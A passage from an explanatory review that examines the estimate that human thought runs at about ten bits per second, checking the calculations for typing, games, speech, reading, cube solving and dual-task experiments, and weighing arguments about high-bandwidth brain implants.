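
where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.4 seconds scores 10 bits per second. In bursts of about 20 seconds, practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second on all four of Fitts's tasks. A follow-up in 1964 found that the rate stayed near ten when he changed how fast or how accurate people had to be. Zheng and Meister cite these results because the subjects had more freedom of movement than someone pressing buttons.

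Each movement in Fitts's experiments had a fixed target, but people often have to follow things that move. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had eleven people use a joystick to follow a target that moved along a line with four levels of predictability. They wanted to separate the movements people made by predicting the target from those they made to correct errors, because only the corrections need new visual information.

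The two can be told apart because corrections come after a delay, which was 230 to 270 milliseconds between eye and hand for ten of the eleven people. Lam and Zénon tested their method on a simulated person, for whom they could compute the true information flow, and their estimates tracked the true values almost perfectly.

In Lam and Zénon's study, people processed between 1 and 12 bits per second, and the rate rose as the target became less predictable. This appears to contradict Hick, who found a constant rate regardless of the number of lamps. Lam and Zénon suggest that people put in only as much effort as the task rewards, and so try less hard when the target is easy to predict. The top of their range agrees well with Fitts's results and fits Zheng and Meister's view that people come close to their capacity only when a task requires it.

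The survey's estimates for two video games are less well supported. In Tetris, players fit falling shapes into rows ten squares wide. Zheng and Meister count 4 orientations and 9 locations for the T-shaped piece, or 36 possible placements. If all 36 are equally likely, each placement carries log₂ 36 = 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces a second, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second, but the preprint gives about 7.

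Multiplying 36 by 3.5 pieces a second and then taking the logarithm gives the 7 (log₂ 126 = 7.0). Wu and colleagues' estimate uses the same order of operations and has the same drawback. Two players each placing one piece a second would convey twice as much information as one player, but a formula that puts the speed inside the logarithm would give them only one bit more.

A rate of 16 to 21 bits per second is too high for ordinary play, though, because the T is one of the most flexible pieces, while a square piece has only nine possible placements. The average over all seven shapes is about 4.4 bits per placement, or 13 to 18 bits per second. This still assumes that every placement is equally likely, although most would wreck the stack. Someone who could see the board would often guess the move correctly, just as a reader often guesses the typist's next letter. The true rate for Tetris could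 therefore be close to 7, but the calculation doesn't show that it is.

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players command armies by keyboard and mouse. Professionals reach 1,000 actions a minute in heavy fighting, or 16.7 a second. Zheng and Meister count each action as one bit, as they do a typist's keystroke, so the preprint's text gives 16.7 bits per second, but its table gives 10. A rate of 10 would fit a player making 600 actions a minute, which may be nearer the pace of a whole match. Neither figure comes from measuring how predictable the actions are. Zheng and Meister expect them to be more predictable than English letters, because players reuse a few keys and often press them several times to give one order. The StarCraft entry therefore shows how fast people can press keys but leaves the information rate largely unknown.

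### Objects at a glance

The highest entry comes from a 1956 study by the engineer George Sziklai, who showed 50 people frames of line drawings. When he showed a frame of 16 objects for half a second, everyone could name at least one, most named two, and only one person named three. Sziklai treated each name as a choice from about 1,000 common nouns that an artist could draw.

A choice among 1,000 options carries 10 bits. The preprint assigns 20 bits to each object, then divides by half a second to get 40 bits per second. That rate is correct for the typical viewer, who named two objects, for a total of 20 bits. The rate would be 20 bits per second for someone who named one object and 60 for the person who named three.

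A different problem is that the viewers could name any objects they liked. Variation that the context leaves undetermined doesn't count as information, and which two of the sixteen drawings a viewer happens to mention may be largely a matter of chance. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 nouns, and 120 pairs among the 16 objects in a frame. If viewers picked their two objects at random, their answers conveyed

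log₂ 499,500 − log₂ 120 = 18.9 − 6.9 = 12 bits

about the frame, or 24 bits per second. If the drawings themselves fully determined which two a viewer named, because some stood out, the figure would rise to 38.

The half second also covers only the time the drawings were visible. People can keep processing an image after it disappears, which is why Wu and colleagues covered their arrows with a mask. If recognising two objects took a full second, the range would fall to between 12 and 19 bits per second. This is probably the least reliable of the high entries.

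### Speech, reading and the entropy of English

Zheng and Meister list two rates for speech in their survey, 39 bits per second for talking and 13 for listening. They calculated the listening rate the same way as the typist's 10 bits per second. Guidelines for instructional talks recommend 160 words a minute, which is 13.3 characters a second, and each character carries about one bit. The talking rate comes from a 2019 study of recordings in 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who multiplied the information per syllable by the number of syllables per second. Languages with more information per syllable tend to be spoken with fewer syllables per second, so the rates were similar across the languages.

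Most of the gap between 39 and 13 bits per second comes from context. Coupé and colleagues allowed for how well the previous syllable predicts the next one, but not for the rest of the sentence or conversation. The lower figure uses one bit per character, which assumes a listener who uses far more of what came before. At 160 words a minute, 39 bits per second would be 2.9 bits per character, close to Shannon's figure of 3.1 bits for a predictor who knows only the two previous letters. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate is lower than 39. At a brisk 200 words a minute and one bit per character, it would be about 17.

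Older figures differ for similar reasons. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects several, including 35 bits per second for speech, 18 for text, 52 for cognition as a whole, and a 1980s estimate of at most 40 for conscious processing. Xie and Alanwar consider such estimates accurate to about an order of magnitude. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviews tend to repeat the same few original estimates. Xie and Alanwar's range for reading, for example, is the one in Zheng and Meister's table.

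The entropy of English per character falls as the reader sees more context, but researchers disagree about whether it levels off. Shannon thought that it did so after about 100 letters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued from Shannon's data that it kept falling towards zero, in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. Scheibner and colleagues found that their language models' estimates were still falling at 10,000 characters. They attribute part of the decline to a growing share of words and word fragments that the models could predict almost with certainty. They reason that if distant text helps mainly by showing what sort of document it is, each character must carry less than half a bit once the reader knows this.

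*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested still longer contexts, using 500 historical books, 500 long scientific documents and four language models. Entropy fell through twelve successive doublings of the context without levelling off. Each doubling lowered entropy by about a fifth less than the one before, so the reductions shrank more slowly than Hilberg's square-root law predicts. Differences between passages were many times larger than the effect of context on any single passage, so a typist's information rate depends more on which manuscript she copies than on how much of it she has already copied.

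*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* reports 3.7 bits per token for 925 stories that people had posted on Reddit, measured with a Llama model. Scheibner and colleagues counted about 4.03 characters per token in narrative text for a smaller Llama model. If the same ratio holds for the Reddit stories, they carry about 0.92 bits per character.

The next table applies these estimates to a typist at 120 words a minute, a listener at 160 and a reader at 238, which Xie and Alanwar give as the usual speed for non-fiction. Rates in the table are in bits per second.

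| Estimate of entropy | Bits per character | Typing | Listening | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon's upper bound at 100 letters | 1.3 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| Zheng and Meister's round number | 1 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Reddit stories, by language model | 0.92 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Shannon's lower bound at 100 letters | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Scheibner and colleagues' ceiling once the reader knows the kind of text | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

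Shannon's bounds are probably the best guide to how much information each letter carries for a person, because he got them from experiments with people. A language model can use the exact wording of text from 10,000 characters earlier, which a human reader mostly can't do. Lynn and colleagues' results also suggest that people's expectations don't fully match the true statistics, so a person meets more surprise per letter than the best available predictor would. The newer estimates are therefore a better measure of how predictable the text is than of how well a typist can predict it.

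If Hilberg was right that the entropy per character falls to zero as a text gets longer, the typist's information rate would also approach zero over a long enough book, though she typed as fast as ever. Any bit rate for language depends on the predictor used to calculate it, and a better predictor lowers the rate even if the person does nothing differently.

Zheng and Meister give a higher reading speed than the one in the table. When people read, their eyes rest on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in 7 to 9 letters. Seven letters in 250 milliseconds is 28 a second, and nine in 200 milliseconds is 45, which gives 28 to 45 bits per second at one bit per letter. That is about 340 to 540 words a minute, well above the 238 that Xie and Alanwar report. One likely reason is that the calculation leaves out the time the eyes spend jumping from spot to spot and going back over earlier words.

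Zheng and Meister write that a speed reader can triple the usual rate to reach 700 words a minute, with some loss of comprehension, which implies an ordinary reading speed of about 233 words a minute. At one bit per character, that is about 20 bits per second. Wu and colleagues cite a higher estimate for reading, about 40 bits per second, from a 1957 paper by John Pierce and John Karlin, *Reading Rates and the Information Rate of a Human Channel*.

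People read 238 words a minute and an advanced typist types 120, so reading is about twice as fast. This ratio doesn't depend on any estimate of entropy, because a character in a given text carries the same number of bits whether it is read or typed. Zheng and Meister call the rates of perception and movement evenly matched, which is true to within a factor of two. But Musk's complaint that output is slower than input is also right for text, and the gap is wider for anyone typing with two thumbs.

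## The argument that thinking, not the link, sets the limit

If fingers and speech are what hold people back, as Musk believes, people should be much faster at tasks that hardly involve them. Zheng and Meister found no such difference, and their case against his plan follows from that:

1. People convey about ten bits per second whether they use their fingers, their voice or their arms.
2. They are about as slow when they only have to take information in.
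3. The limit therefore lies between the senses and the muscles, where people pursue one train of thought at a time.
4. An implant that bypassed the muscles would still have to wait for that train of thought, so it would also carry about ten bits per second.

Steps 1 and 2 are true to within a factor of about four, which is accurate enough to rule out fingers as the cause of a thousandfold delay. Steps 3 and 4 are harder to establish.

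Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think far faster than they can speak "the Musk illusion". At ten bits per second, a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second. Zheng and Meister suggest that having so many options makes it feel as if she could pursue them all at once, though she can pursue only one.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk could communicate with a computer as well by telephone as through a brain implant, because engineers designed the telephone to match human language. According to The Transmitter, dial-up modems sent up to about 50,000 bits per second over telephone lines, but Zheng and Meister argue that a person talking produces too little information to use that capacity.

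The illusion explains why people might be wrong about the speed of their own thoughts, but it isn't evidence that they are, because someone whose thoughts really ran a hundred times faster than her speech would have the same feeling.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, supports Zheng and Meister's conclusion. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, he says he thinks nature has built a speed limit into conscious thought and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He took no part in the study, though Zheng and Meister thank him for commenting on an early draft. His support is an expert's judgement and adds no new measurement, and he also said that nobody really knows why the limit exists.

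### The blindfolded cube and Twenty Questions

Zheng and Meister's best evidence that taking information in is slow comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the scrambled cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory, so the seeing comes before nearly all the movement. In January 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent studying the cube.

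A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or 2^65 (the preprint of the paper gives the exponent of ten as 16, a misprint). If all of them are equally likely, knowing which one he faced took 65 bits, and

65 bits / 5.5 s = 11.8 bits/s

Finger speed can't explain this rate, because he only turned the cube over a few times, at a leisurely pace, while studying it.

The record also puts an upper limit on how much a perfect brain link could have helped him. Over the whole attempt, he handled 65 bits in 12.78 seconds, or 5.1 bits per second. A machine that read his solution from his brain and turned the cube instantly would have saved 7.3 seconds and raised his rate to 11.8 bits per second, a little over twice as fast.

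Zheng and Meister also argue that if the hands were a serious limit, blindfolded solvers would spend far longer turning the cube than studying it, whereas they spend roughly as long on each. This is weaker evidence, because competitors choose their methods to minimise total time, and a method with less memorising but more turns would shift the balance without any change in the solver's brain or hands.

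The solver also has to memorise what he sees while studying the cube, so the 11.8 bits per second could be the speed of memorising, with perception itself running faster. Results from the card-memorising contests can't separate the two speeds, because those contestants have to memorise too.

Solvers are still getting faster. The record fell from 15.50 seconds in 2019 to 12 seconds in February 2024, when Cherry beat his own time. Measured over the whole attempt, the rate rose from 4.2 to 5.4 bits per second. Five years of fierce competition raised it by less than a third, as one would expect of people working close to a limit.

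Zheng and Meister use the game of Twenty Questions to estimate the speed of thought without sensory input or movement. One player thinks of a thing, and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes/no questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish 2^20 things, about a million. Zheng and Meister reason that if the guesser usually wins, the thinker can choose among about a million things in the few seconds she has to think of one. Her choice then carries 20 bits, and if it took two seconds, her rate was ten bits per second.

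This is their only estimate for pure thought, so the prediction about implants depends heavily on it, but it is also their loosest figure. Nobody timed the thinker, and if "elephant" came to her in half a second, the same 20 bits would give 40 bits per second. On the other hand, players choose elephants far more often than astrolabes, so a typical choice carries fewer than 20 bits. Even if the guesser always wins, that shows only that the choice carried at most 20 bits, because 20 answers can't convey more. The game is good evidence that a single deliberate thought carries little information. It is weak evidence of how quickly one such thought can follow another, or of what else was in the thinker's head at the time.

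### One thing at a time

The evidence that people handle one decision at a time is much stronger. Psychologists have studied this limit since 1931, when C. W. Telford found that people respond more slowly to a signal that comes soon after another. He called the delay the psychological refractory period, after the brief pause a neuron needs between spikes.

In a typical dual-task experiment, a person hears a tone and, a fraction of a second later, sees a letter. She names the tone's pitch and presses the key that matches the letter. The experimenter varies the gap between the two signals. When the gap is long, the person does both tasks at normal speed. As it shrinks, she still names the pitch about as fast, but she takes longer and longer to respond to the letter. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed decades of such experiments and concluded that people can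 choose only one response at a time.

Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose the response and 100 to carry it out, so that either task alone takes 400. The letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds after the tone, but she is still choosing her response to the tone until 300. Only then can she choose a key, which takes her until 500, and she presses it at 600. That is 550 milliseconds after the letter appeared, a delay of 150 compared with doing the letter task alone. If the letter had appeared 10 milliseconds sooner, she would still have pressed the key at 600, and the delay would have been 160. In many experiments the delay grows by nearly a millisecond for each millisecond cut from the gap between the two signals.

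The delay in responding to the second signal remains even when the gap between the signals is always the same, so it doesn't arise simply because people don't know when the second signal will come, an explanation Pashler considered. The delay nearly disappears when the first signal needs no response. It also appears when people answer with a hand and their voice, a hand and a foot, their voice and a foot, or a hand and their eyes, so it doesn't come from the hands. Pashler thought the bottleneck probably also covers retrieving things from memory, which would extend it from pressing keys to thinking in general.

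*Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* reports that doing two tasks at once can delay a response by several hundred milliseconds. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) estimate that when people think one step at a time, each step takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, or two to ten steps a second.

Doing things one at a time isn't necessarily slow, since a computer chip that handles one instruction at a time can still handle billions a second. A person taking two to ten steps a second conveys ten bits per second only if each step conveys one to five bits, which means choosing among 2 to 32 equally likely options. If she chose among a thousand such options at every step, she would convey about 20 to 100 bits per second. The refractory period supports Zheng and Meister's claim that people think one step at a time, but the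 estimate of ten bits per second has to come from the measured tasks.

Zheng and Meister also point out that people at a noisy party can follow only one conversation. At the listening rate of 13 bits per second per conversation, someone who followed ten would take in 130 bits per second. The ear separates sounds of different pitch in parallel, so it doesn't seem to impose the limit. The brain selects one speaker early, before it has divided the sound into words. Zheng and Meister call this a "deplorable bug", because hearing all the gossip would be more useful than hearing a hundredth of it.

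Chess players compete against a clock, so being able to examine several lines of play at once would give them a large advantage. Yet even grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Part of their skill may still work in parallel. Zheng and Meister say that players decide "at least in part" by planning, and a grandmaster who recognises a familiar position may have discarded most of the legal moves before she starts to plan. She can report only the serial part, because she has to report it in words, which come one at a time.

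### What practice can change

Some psychologists think that practice can remove the bottleneck. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001), students heard a tone and saw a circle on a screen at the same moment. They said "one", "two" or "three" for a low, medium or high tone while pressing one of three keys to show where the circle was. The experimenters gave neither task priority and paid bonuses for speed. They ran five sessions and analysed the results of seven people, who each did each task about 2,000 times.

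The key task may have been so easy that people finished choosing a key before they began choosing a word. Schumacher and colleagues therefore ran another version with eleven new people and four keys that did not line up with the positions on the screen, which made the two tasks about equally hard. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

| Version, task and session | One task alone | Both at once | Cost of doing both |
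| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy keys: naming the tone, session 2 | 604 | 725 | 121 |
| Easy keys: naming the tone, session 5 | 445 | 456 | 11 |
| Easy keys: pressing the key, session 2 | 306 | 352 | 46 |
| Easy keys: pressing the key, session 5 | 279 | 283 | 4 |
| Hard keys: naming the tone, session 2 | 656 | 1,178 | 522 |
| Hard keys: naming the tone, session 6 | 469 | 565 | 96 |
| Hard keys: pressing the key, session 2 | 673 | 965 | 292 |
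| Hard keys: pressing the key, session 6 | 466 | 522 | 56 |

With the easy keys, the slowdown from doing both tasks together almost disappeared. With the hard keys, it fell sharply but differed greatly between people. By the last session, five of the eleven had almost no slowdown, while four were still about 170 milliseconds slower. Schumacher and colleagues think some people schedule their tasks boldly and others cautiously.

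Schumacher and colleagues also brought back the people who had practised with the easy keys, told them to prioritise the tone task, and varied the gap between the signals. The delay returned, and errors on the keys rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent at the shortest gap. They took this as a sign that the classic delay comes partly from the instruction to finish one task first.

Their critics ran two experiments, reported in *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004), that reduced the confounding effects they thought had hidden the interference between tasks in earlier work. The interference reappeared, and they concluded that the brain has a built-in central limit. *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* offers evidence against such a limit. Its researchers gave practised people the classic test with varying gaps between the two tasks. All four experiments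 showed some remaining interference, but none showed the pattern of delay that a bottleneck would produce.

The newest study supports the critics. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, Torsten Schubert and two colleagues had people indicate the size of a circle with the right hand while naming the pitch of a tone, for up to 12 days. People became faster and made fewer mistakes, but even slight changes to the tasks slowed them down and brought the errors back. Schubert thinks practice teaches the brain to arrange the steps so that they no longer interfere with each other, but that they still don't run fully in parallel.

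Reaction times alone may never show whether practice removes the bottleneck or only shortens it. If practice cuts the stage of choosing a response to 50 milliseconds, one task delays another only when both reach that stage within 50 milliseconds of each other, and the delay is at most 50 milliseconds. Averaged over many trials, a bottleneck that short would be hard to tell from no bottleneck.

For the argument about implants, the disagreement matters less than it seems. In the easy version, a correct word and a correct key press each carried log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits. After practice people gave both within 456 milliseconds, so they conveyed

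3.2 bits / 0.456 s = 7 bits/s

ignoring errors and the pauses between trials. Pressing the keys alone gave 5.7 bits per second. Even near-perfect sharing between the voice and the fingers therefore added only about a fifth to the rate, and it left people below ten. It also took thousands of repetitions of the same few responses. Someone telling an AI what she wants is rarely repeating a drill, and Schubert's results suggest that the cost returns as soon as the drill changes.

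### Fast listening and silent speech

Listening is more likely to have unused speed. The listening rate of 13 bits per second assumes a pace that audiences find comfortable, not the fastest they can follow. At the double speed Musk sometimes uses for podcasts, he would take in about 27 bits per second if he missed nothing. The speaker's mouth may therefore cause much of the slowness of conversation, as Musk claims.

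But being able to follow a fast talker doesn't show that a person could compose a message at the same speed, because a listener only has to understand words that someone else has chosen.

Silent speech is closer to what an implant would read. People talking to themselves don't have to pronounce anything and can leave out most of the words. A shopper who thinks "milk" may mean that the milk has run out, that the shop on the corner closes at eight and that she had better leave now. Dividing the length of that full version by the time the thought took would give thousands of words a minute, but it would count words she never selected. Like a meme, the single word only had to pick out one familiar situation from the other things she might have thought.

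For the same reason, neither side can easily use an estimate of silent speech. Converting it to bits requires knowing how many different thoughts the person might have had at that moment and how likely each one was, and no experimenter controls that. Jiang suspects that silent speech has the same limits of attention and working memory as deliberate choice, but he leaves the speed of any inner stream for experiments to determine.

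### No agreed cause

Zheng and Meister's case would be stronger if they could explain why people can think about only one thing at a time. They admit that they can't, and they find the usual explanations inadequate.

A spike carries about 2 bits, and a typical neuron in the cortex fires a few spikes a second, so a single neuron can convey about ten bits per second, as much as the whole person. Some single neurons in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the monkey can. This evidence counts against the explanation that human throughput is slow because neurons are noisy and the brain needs a great many of them to do anything reliably.

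Another possible explanation is that thoughts compete for some limited resource. Meister told The Transmitter that psychologists are "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is. It doesn't seem to be neurons. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how macaques decide between two options, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, equivalent to the number in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, the area scientists most associate with planning and decisions, has about a billion, roughly 5,000 times as many as a fly.

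These comparisons show that making a decision takes few neurons, but each model makes only one kind of decision. People can take on a task they have never done before, such as raising the left hand whenever someone says a word beginning with "b", and drop it a moment later. Zheng and Meister suspect that the brain needs so many neurons for this flexibility. Making a cup of tea involves 45 subtasks, and a driver's attention jumps between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard. Each jump requires the brain to connect different inputs to different actions within a fraction of a second.

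Zylberberg and colleagues had already built a model of this kind, which Zheng and Meister don't discuss. They simulated a network of neurons with a "router" between the senses and the responses. Separate groups of neurons hold the instructions for different tasks, and each group opens only the part of the router that its task needs. These groups inhibit one another, so the route for the second task stays closed while the first is running. Sensory neurons keep the second signal active until the first response resets the network. The simulation matched human reaction times in refractory-period experiments, including their variation from trial to trial.

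In this model, people think serially because two tasks sharing one set of flexible connections would interfere with each other, and extra neurons wouldn't necessarily help. The model would also explain the practice effects if a well-rehearsed task gradually acquired its own fixed route. But Zylberberg and colleagues built the competition between instructions into the network and simulated only two tasks. They showed that such a circuit could produce the bottleneck, but nobody has shown that the brain works this way.

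Zheng and Meister also suggest an evolutionary explanation. The first animals with nervous systems probably used them to swim towards food and away from danger. An animal following a smell is in only one place, so it needs to consider only the next move from there. If human thought grew out of this machinery, it would move through ideas in the same way, one step at a time. Zheng and Meister see a trace of this in the imagined walks that memory champions use to memorize lists, as if the brain handled abstract items best when it treated them as places.

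The story is plausible but hard to test. It also explains less than it appears to, because an animal choosing where to swim would benefit from comparing several routes before setting off. Zheng and Meister concede that it doesn't explain how the brain's circuits enforce the constraint.

Jiang also draws on the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who observed that mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while their electrical rhythms have kept nearly the same frequencies. Buzsáki suggests that muscles may determine these frequencies, since the proteins that contract them are much the same in all mammals and the brain's commands have to reach them on time. A brain that has always worked at the speed of a body would have had no use for intentions formed a thousand times faster. If that is right, Musk is correct that the body limits thought, but the limit developed over millions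 of years of evolution, and bypassing the fingers now would not remove it.

Flies may have the same mismatch. Zheng and Meister used published measurements of how a tethered fruit fly turns when the scene around it rotates to calculate that its behaviour conveyed 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in a fly's visual system conveys about a hundred times as much about the same kind of motion. Zheng and Meister caution that the measurement covers only one direction of steering, and a fly in free flight may convey more. Still, if flies have the mismatch too, its cause is unlikely to be language or anything else special to human thought.

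Meister now plans to look for the cause directly. Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that he and Ueli Rutishauser, who works at Caltech and the Cedars-Sinai hospital, will record single neurons in the frontal cortex of people with epilepsy while the patients do fast, complicated tasks such as driving a simulated car. The patients already have electrodes in place so that doctors can monitor their seizures.

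### From the body to an implant

Every rate in Zheng and Meister's survey comes from a person using a natural body. The typist used her fingers, the speakers used their mouths, and the blindfolded solver had to turn the cube to show what he had taken in. Jiang points out that the brain might still carry a faster stream of plans or meanings, because these measurements would not detect a stream that never reached a finger or a tongue. The claim that an implant would carry ten bits per second is therefore a prediction, though Meister sometimes states it as a fact.

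The prediction is reasonable. The solver's 5.5 seconds of study and the delays in Pashler's review both suggest a limit that remains when the muscles have little to do. A hidden stream of faster thought should also improve decisions that are quick to report. A chess player who could think a hundred times faster than she could report should choose better moves, since she needs to report only one of them. Yet grandmasters search one line at a time, even though moving a piece doesn't require it.

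The limit is less certain for unconscious processing. Meister told Neith that the survey covers mostly conscious activity, and that the brain could in principle process far more without awareness. He has seen no proven case of this, but would like to find one in which someone learned or responded much faster than expected.

He and Zheng tried to estimate how much unconscious learning could amount to, using experiments in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. In ordinary surroundings, a kitten sees edges at all angles across 180 degrees. Among the stripes, allowing for tilts of its head, it saw only about 40 degrees. Learning this change perfectly takes

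log₂(180/40) = 2.2 bits

for weeks of looking. The calculation is correct, but it covers only what the kitten learned about the angles of edges in general. It assumes that nothing else the kitten saw left a trace, which is the point in dispute.

An experiment could refute the prediction. Suppose an implant user spends months memorizing 3,000 random digits, which hold about 10,000 bits at 3.3 bits each. Because she already knows them, reading speed can't limit her, and because they are random, an AI in the decoder can't predict them. Reciting them aloud at four a second would convey 13 bits per second. If she could send them through the implant in 100 seconds with few errors, the rate would be 100 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister would be wrong. A rate of 20 or even 40 bits per second would not refute them, since some of the rates in their own survey are that high.

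Musk could fairly object that reciting digits is serial by nature, and that he means the speed of mental pictures. To test this, a user with an implant could study several grids of 100 tiles, each tile randomly red, blue, green or yellow, so that each grid holds 200 bits. She could study them for as long as she liked, then recall them one after another, a second apart, while the implant tried to read the colours. If it got most of them right, a mental picture would hold far more information than Twenty Questions suggests, and a high-bandwidth link could transmit it.

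The grids must be out of sight during the test, because a device that read the colours from her visual cortex while she looked at them could easily exceed ten bits per second, but the information would come from the grid and a camera could have supplied it.

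## The argument that the limit is real but wide links still matter

Some scientists accept that people make deliberate choices at about ten bits per second but still want high-bandwidth links between brains and machines. They argue that the figure leaves out much of what the body does and much of what a person wants from a device. Most of their arguments concern people who have lost movement, speech or sight, and do little to support Musk's plan for keeping up with AI.

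### Standing, walking and tripping

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. But he said they had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* in *Nature Neuroscience*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites it as an example of how the low figure upsets people.

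The title's literal claim is not in dispute, because Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that information flows from the senses at a billion bits per second. The open question is how much information people's unconscious movements convey.

The task-based measure can include such movements. For a passenger standing on a moving bus, the context is the lurching of the bus, and her corrections convey information to the extent that they match the lurches. If the bus lurches twice a second, in one of eight directions and with one of four strengths, each lurch carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, for a total of 10 bits per second. Her corrections can't convey more than that about the lurches, however many muscles she uses. Uneven ground or a gust of wind would add to the total.

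People who tracked a moving target with a joystick conveyed up to 12 bits per second, even though the target moved only along a line. Balance involves several directions at once, so Sauerbrei is probably right that the total exceeds 10 bits per second. It is unclear by how much, and he gave the newspaper no figure.

These signals matter a great deal for a device that moves a paralysed person's legs, because a machine that receives only the decision to walk has to keep its own balance. They matter much less for a merger with AI, because the corrections that keep a passenger upright contain nothing she would want to tell a computer.

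### Adding up the joints

Paradromics, a Texas company that makes brain implants, has put a number on the moving body. It has a commercial interest in wide links. Its chief executive, Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, counts 14 major joint groups, such as the shoulders, knees and neck. He gives each of them ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

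14 joint groups × log₂ 10 bits × 10 samples/s = 465 bits/s

Angle still accepts that deliberate choice is slow, at a rate below 100 bits per second. He jokes that the screen of a 1989 Game Boy could display the thoughts of about 27,000 people at 100 bits per second each. He concludes that slow minds hold back capable bodies, and says this undermines the idea that faster input and output would let people transcend their limits. Angle, who heads a rival implant company, therefore agrees with Zheng and Meister about the main point of Musk's argument.

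The figure of 465 bits per second is much too high as an information rate. The calculation treats all ten positions of a joint as equally likely at every sample, so a knee could go from straight to fully bent and back in a fifth of a second. Crediting a typist with 4.76 bits per key because the keyboard has 27 symbols is the same mistake. If a joint can only stay where it is or move to either neighbouring position, and all three are equally likely, a sample carries log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits and the total falls to 222 bits per second. If the joint stays put nine times in ten, the total is about 80.

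Even 80 is right only if the joints move independently, but a walker's legs alternate and her arms swing in time with them. It also counts movements that make no difference to what the person is doing, such as shifts of a typist's elbows. Angle acknowledges that anatomy rules out many combinations of positions. He also points out that people can control many joints to within a degree and that the body has more than 200 ways to move. Measuring more finely, such as recording a scratch of the toe in microns, would raise the number, but the added detail would not matter to the action.

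Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, a shorter version for general readers, goes further than Angle. It claims that people whose conscious decisions ran at ten bits per second couldn't manage the simplest daily tasks, and that a pianist who reads music, listens and works the pedals must far exceed that rate. But the ten-bit figure counts only the choices people make, and Zheng and Meister agree that the brain processes vastly more information to reach each one.

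*Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements* (Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues, 2013) introduced a better way to measure the information in body movement. A performer carried out a sequence of movements and then repeated it as exactly as possible, and the researchers counted only what the two performances shared. A newborn's flailing looks complex but would score very low, because the baby couldn't repeat it. A steady movement in a straight line also scores low, however exactly the performer repeats it, because it is easy to predict.

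Their method predicts each position from the two before it and keeps only the part it failed to predict. It then removes the overlap between parts of the body that move together, since the researchers consider it "invalid" simply to add up the rates for each part. For each independent dimension that remains, one frame of the recording carries

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits

before a small correction, where ρ is the correlation between the unpredictable parts of the two performances. A correlation of 0.9 gives 1.2 bits per frame, and a correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.2. For a segment of one ballet exercise, the result was about 160 bits per second.

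This is a third of Angle's figure but 16 times the typist's rate and more than three times the highest entry in Zheng and Meister's table. If the dancer's task is to reproduce every detail, every detail counts under their definition too, so dancing could be an exception to the ten-bit rule. However, the method's predictor is weak, like Shannon's predictor that uses only the two previous letters and so gives the typist a rate of 31 bits per second instead of ten. A ballet teacher who knew the exercise could predict much of what came next, and the dancer's rate calculated from her predictions would be far lower.

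The estimate also depends heavily on the recording. In a test on one dance, adding noise equivalent to half a millimetre of movement at the dancer's toe could halve the result. The ballet figure is good evidence that skilled movement can carry more controllable detail than typing, but not a reliable measure of how much more.

### Finishing the task and losing the game

Angle's stronger argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of human throughput. He imagines a carnival game called CAT DOG BASKETBALL, in which the player stands ten feet from two hoops and watches a screen. The player shoots at the left hoop when the screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog, so each picture requires a one-bit decision.

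A blind and paralysed player could play with a camera, a voice interface and a robotic arm. He would hear that the picture showed a cat and say "left", and the arm would shoot. The correct ball would go through the correct hoop, but he would miss the experience that is the point of playing.

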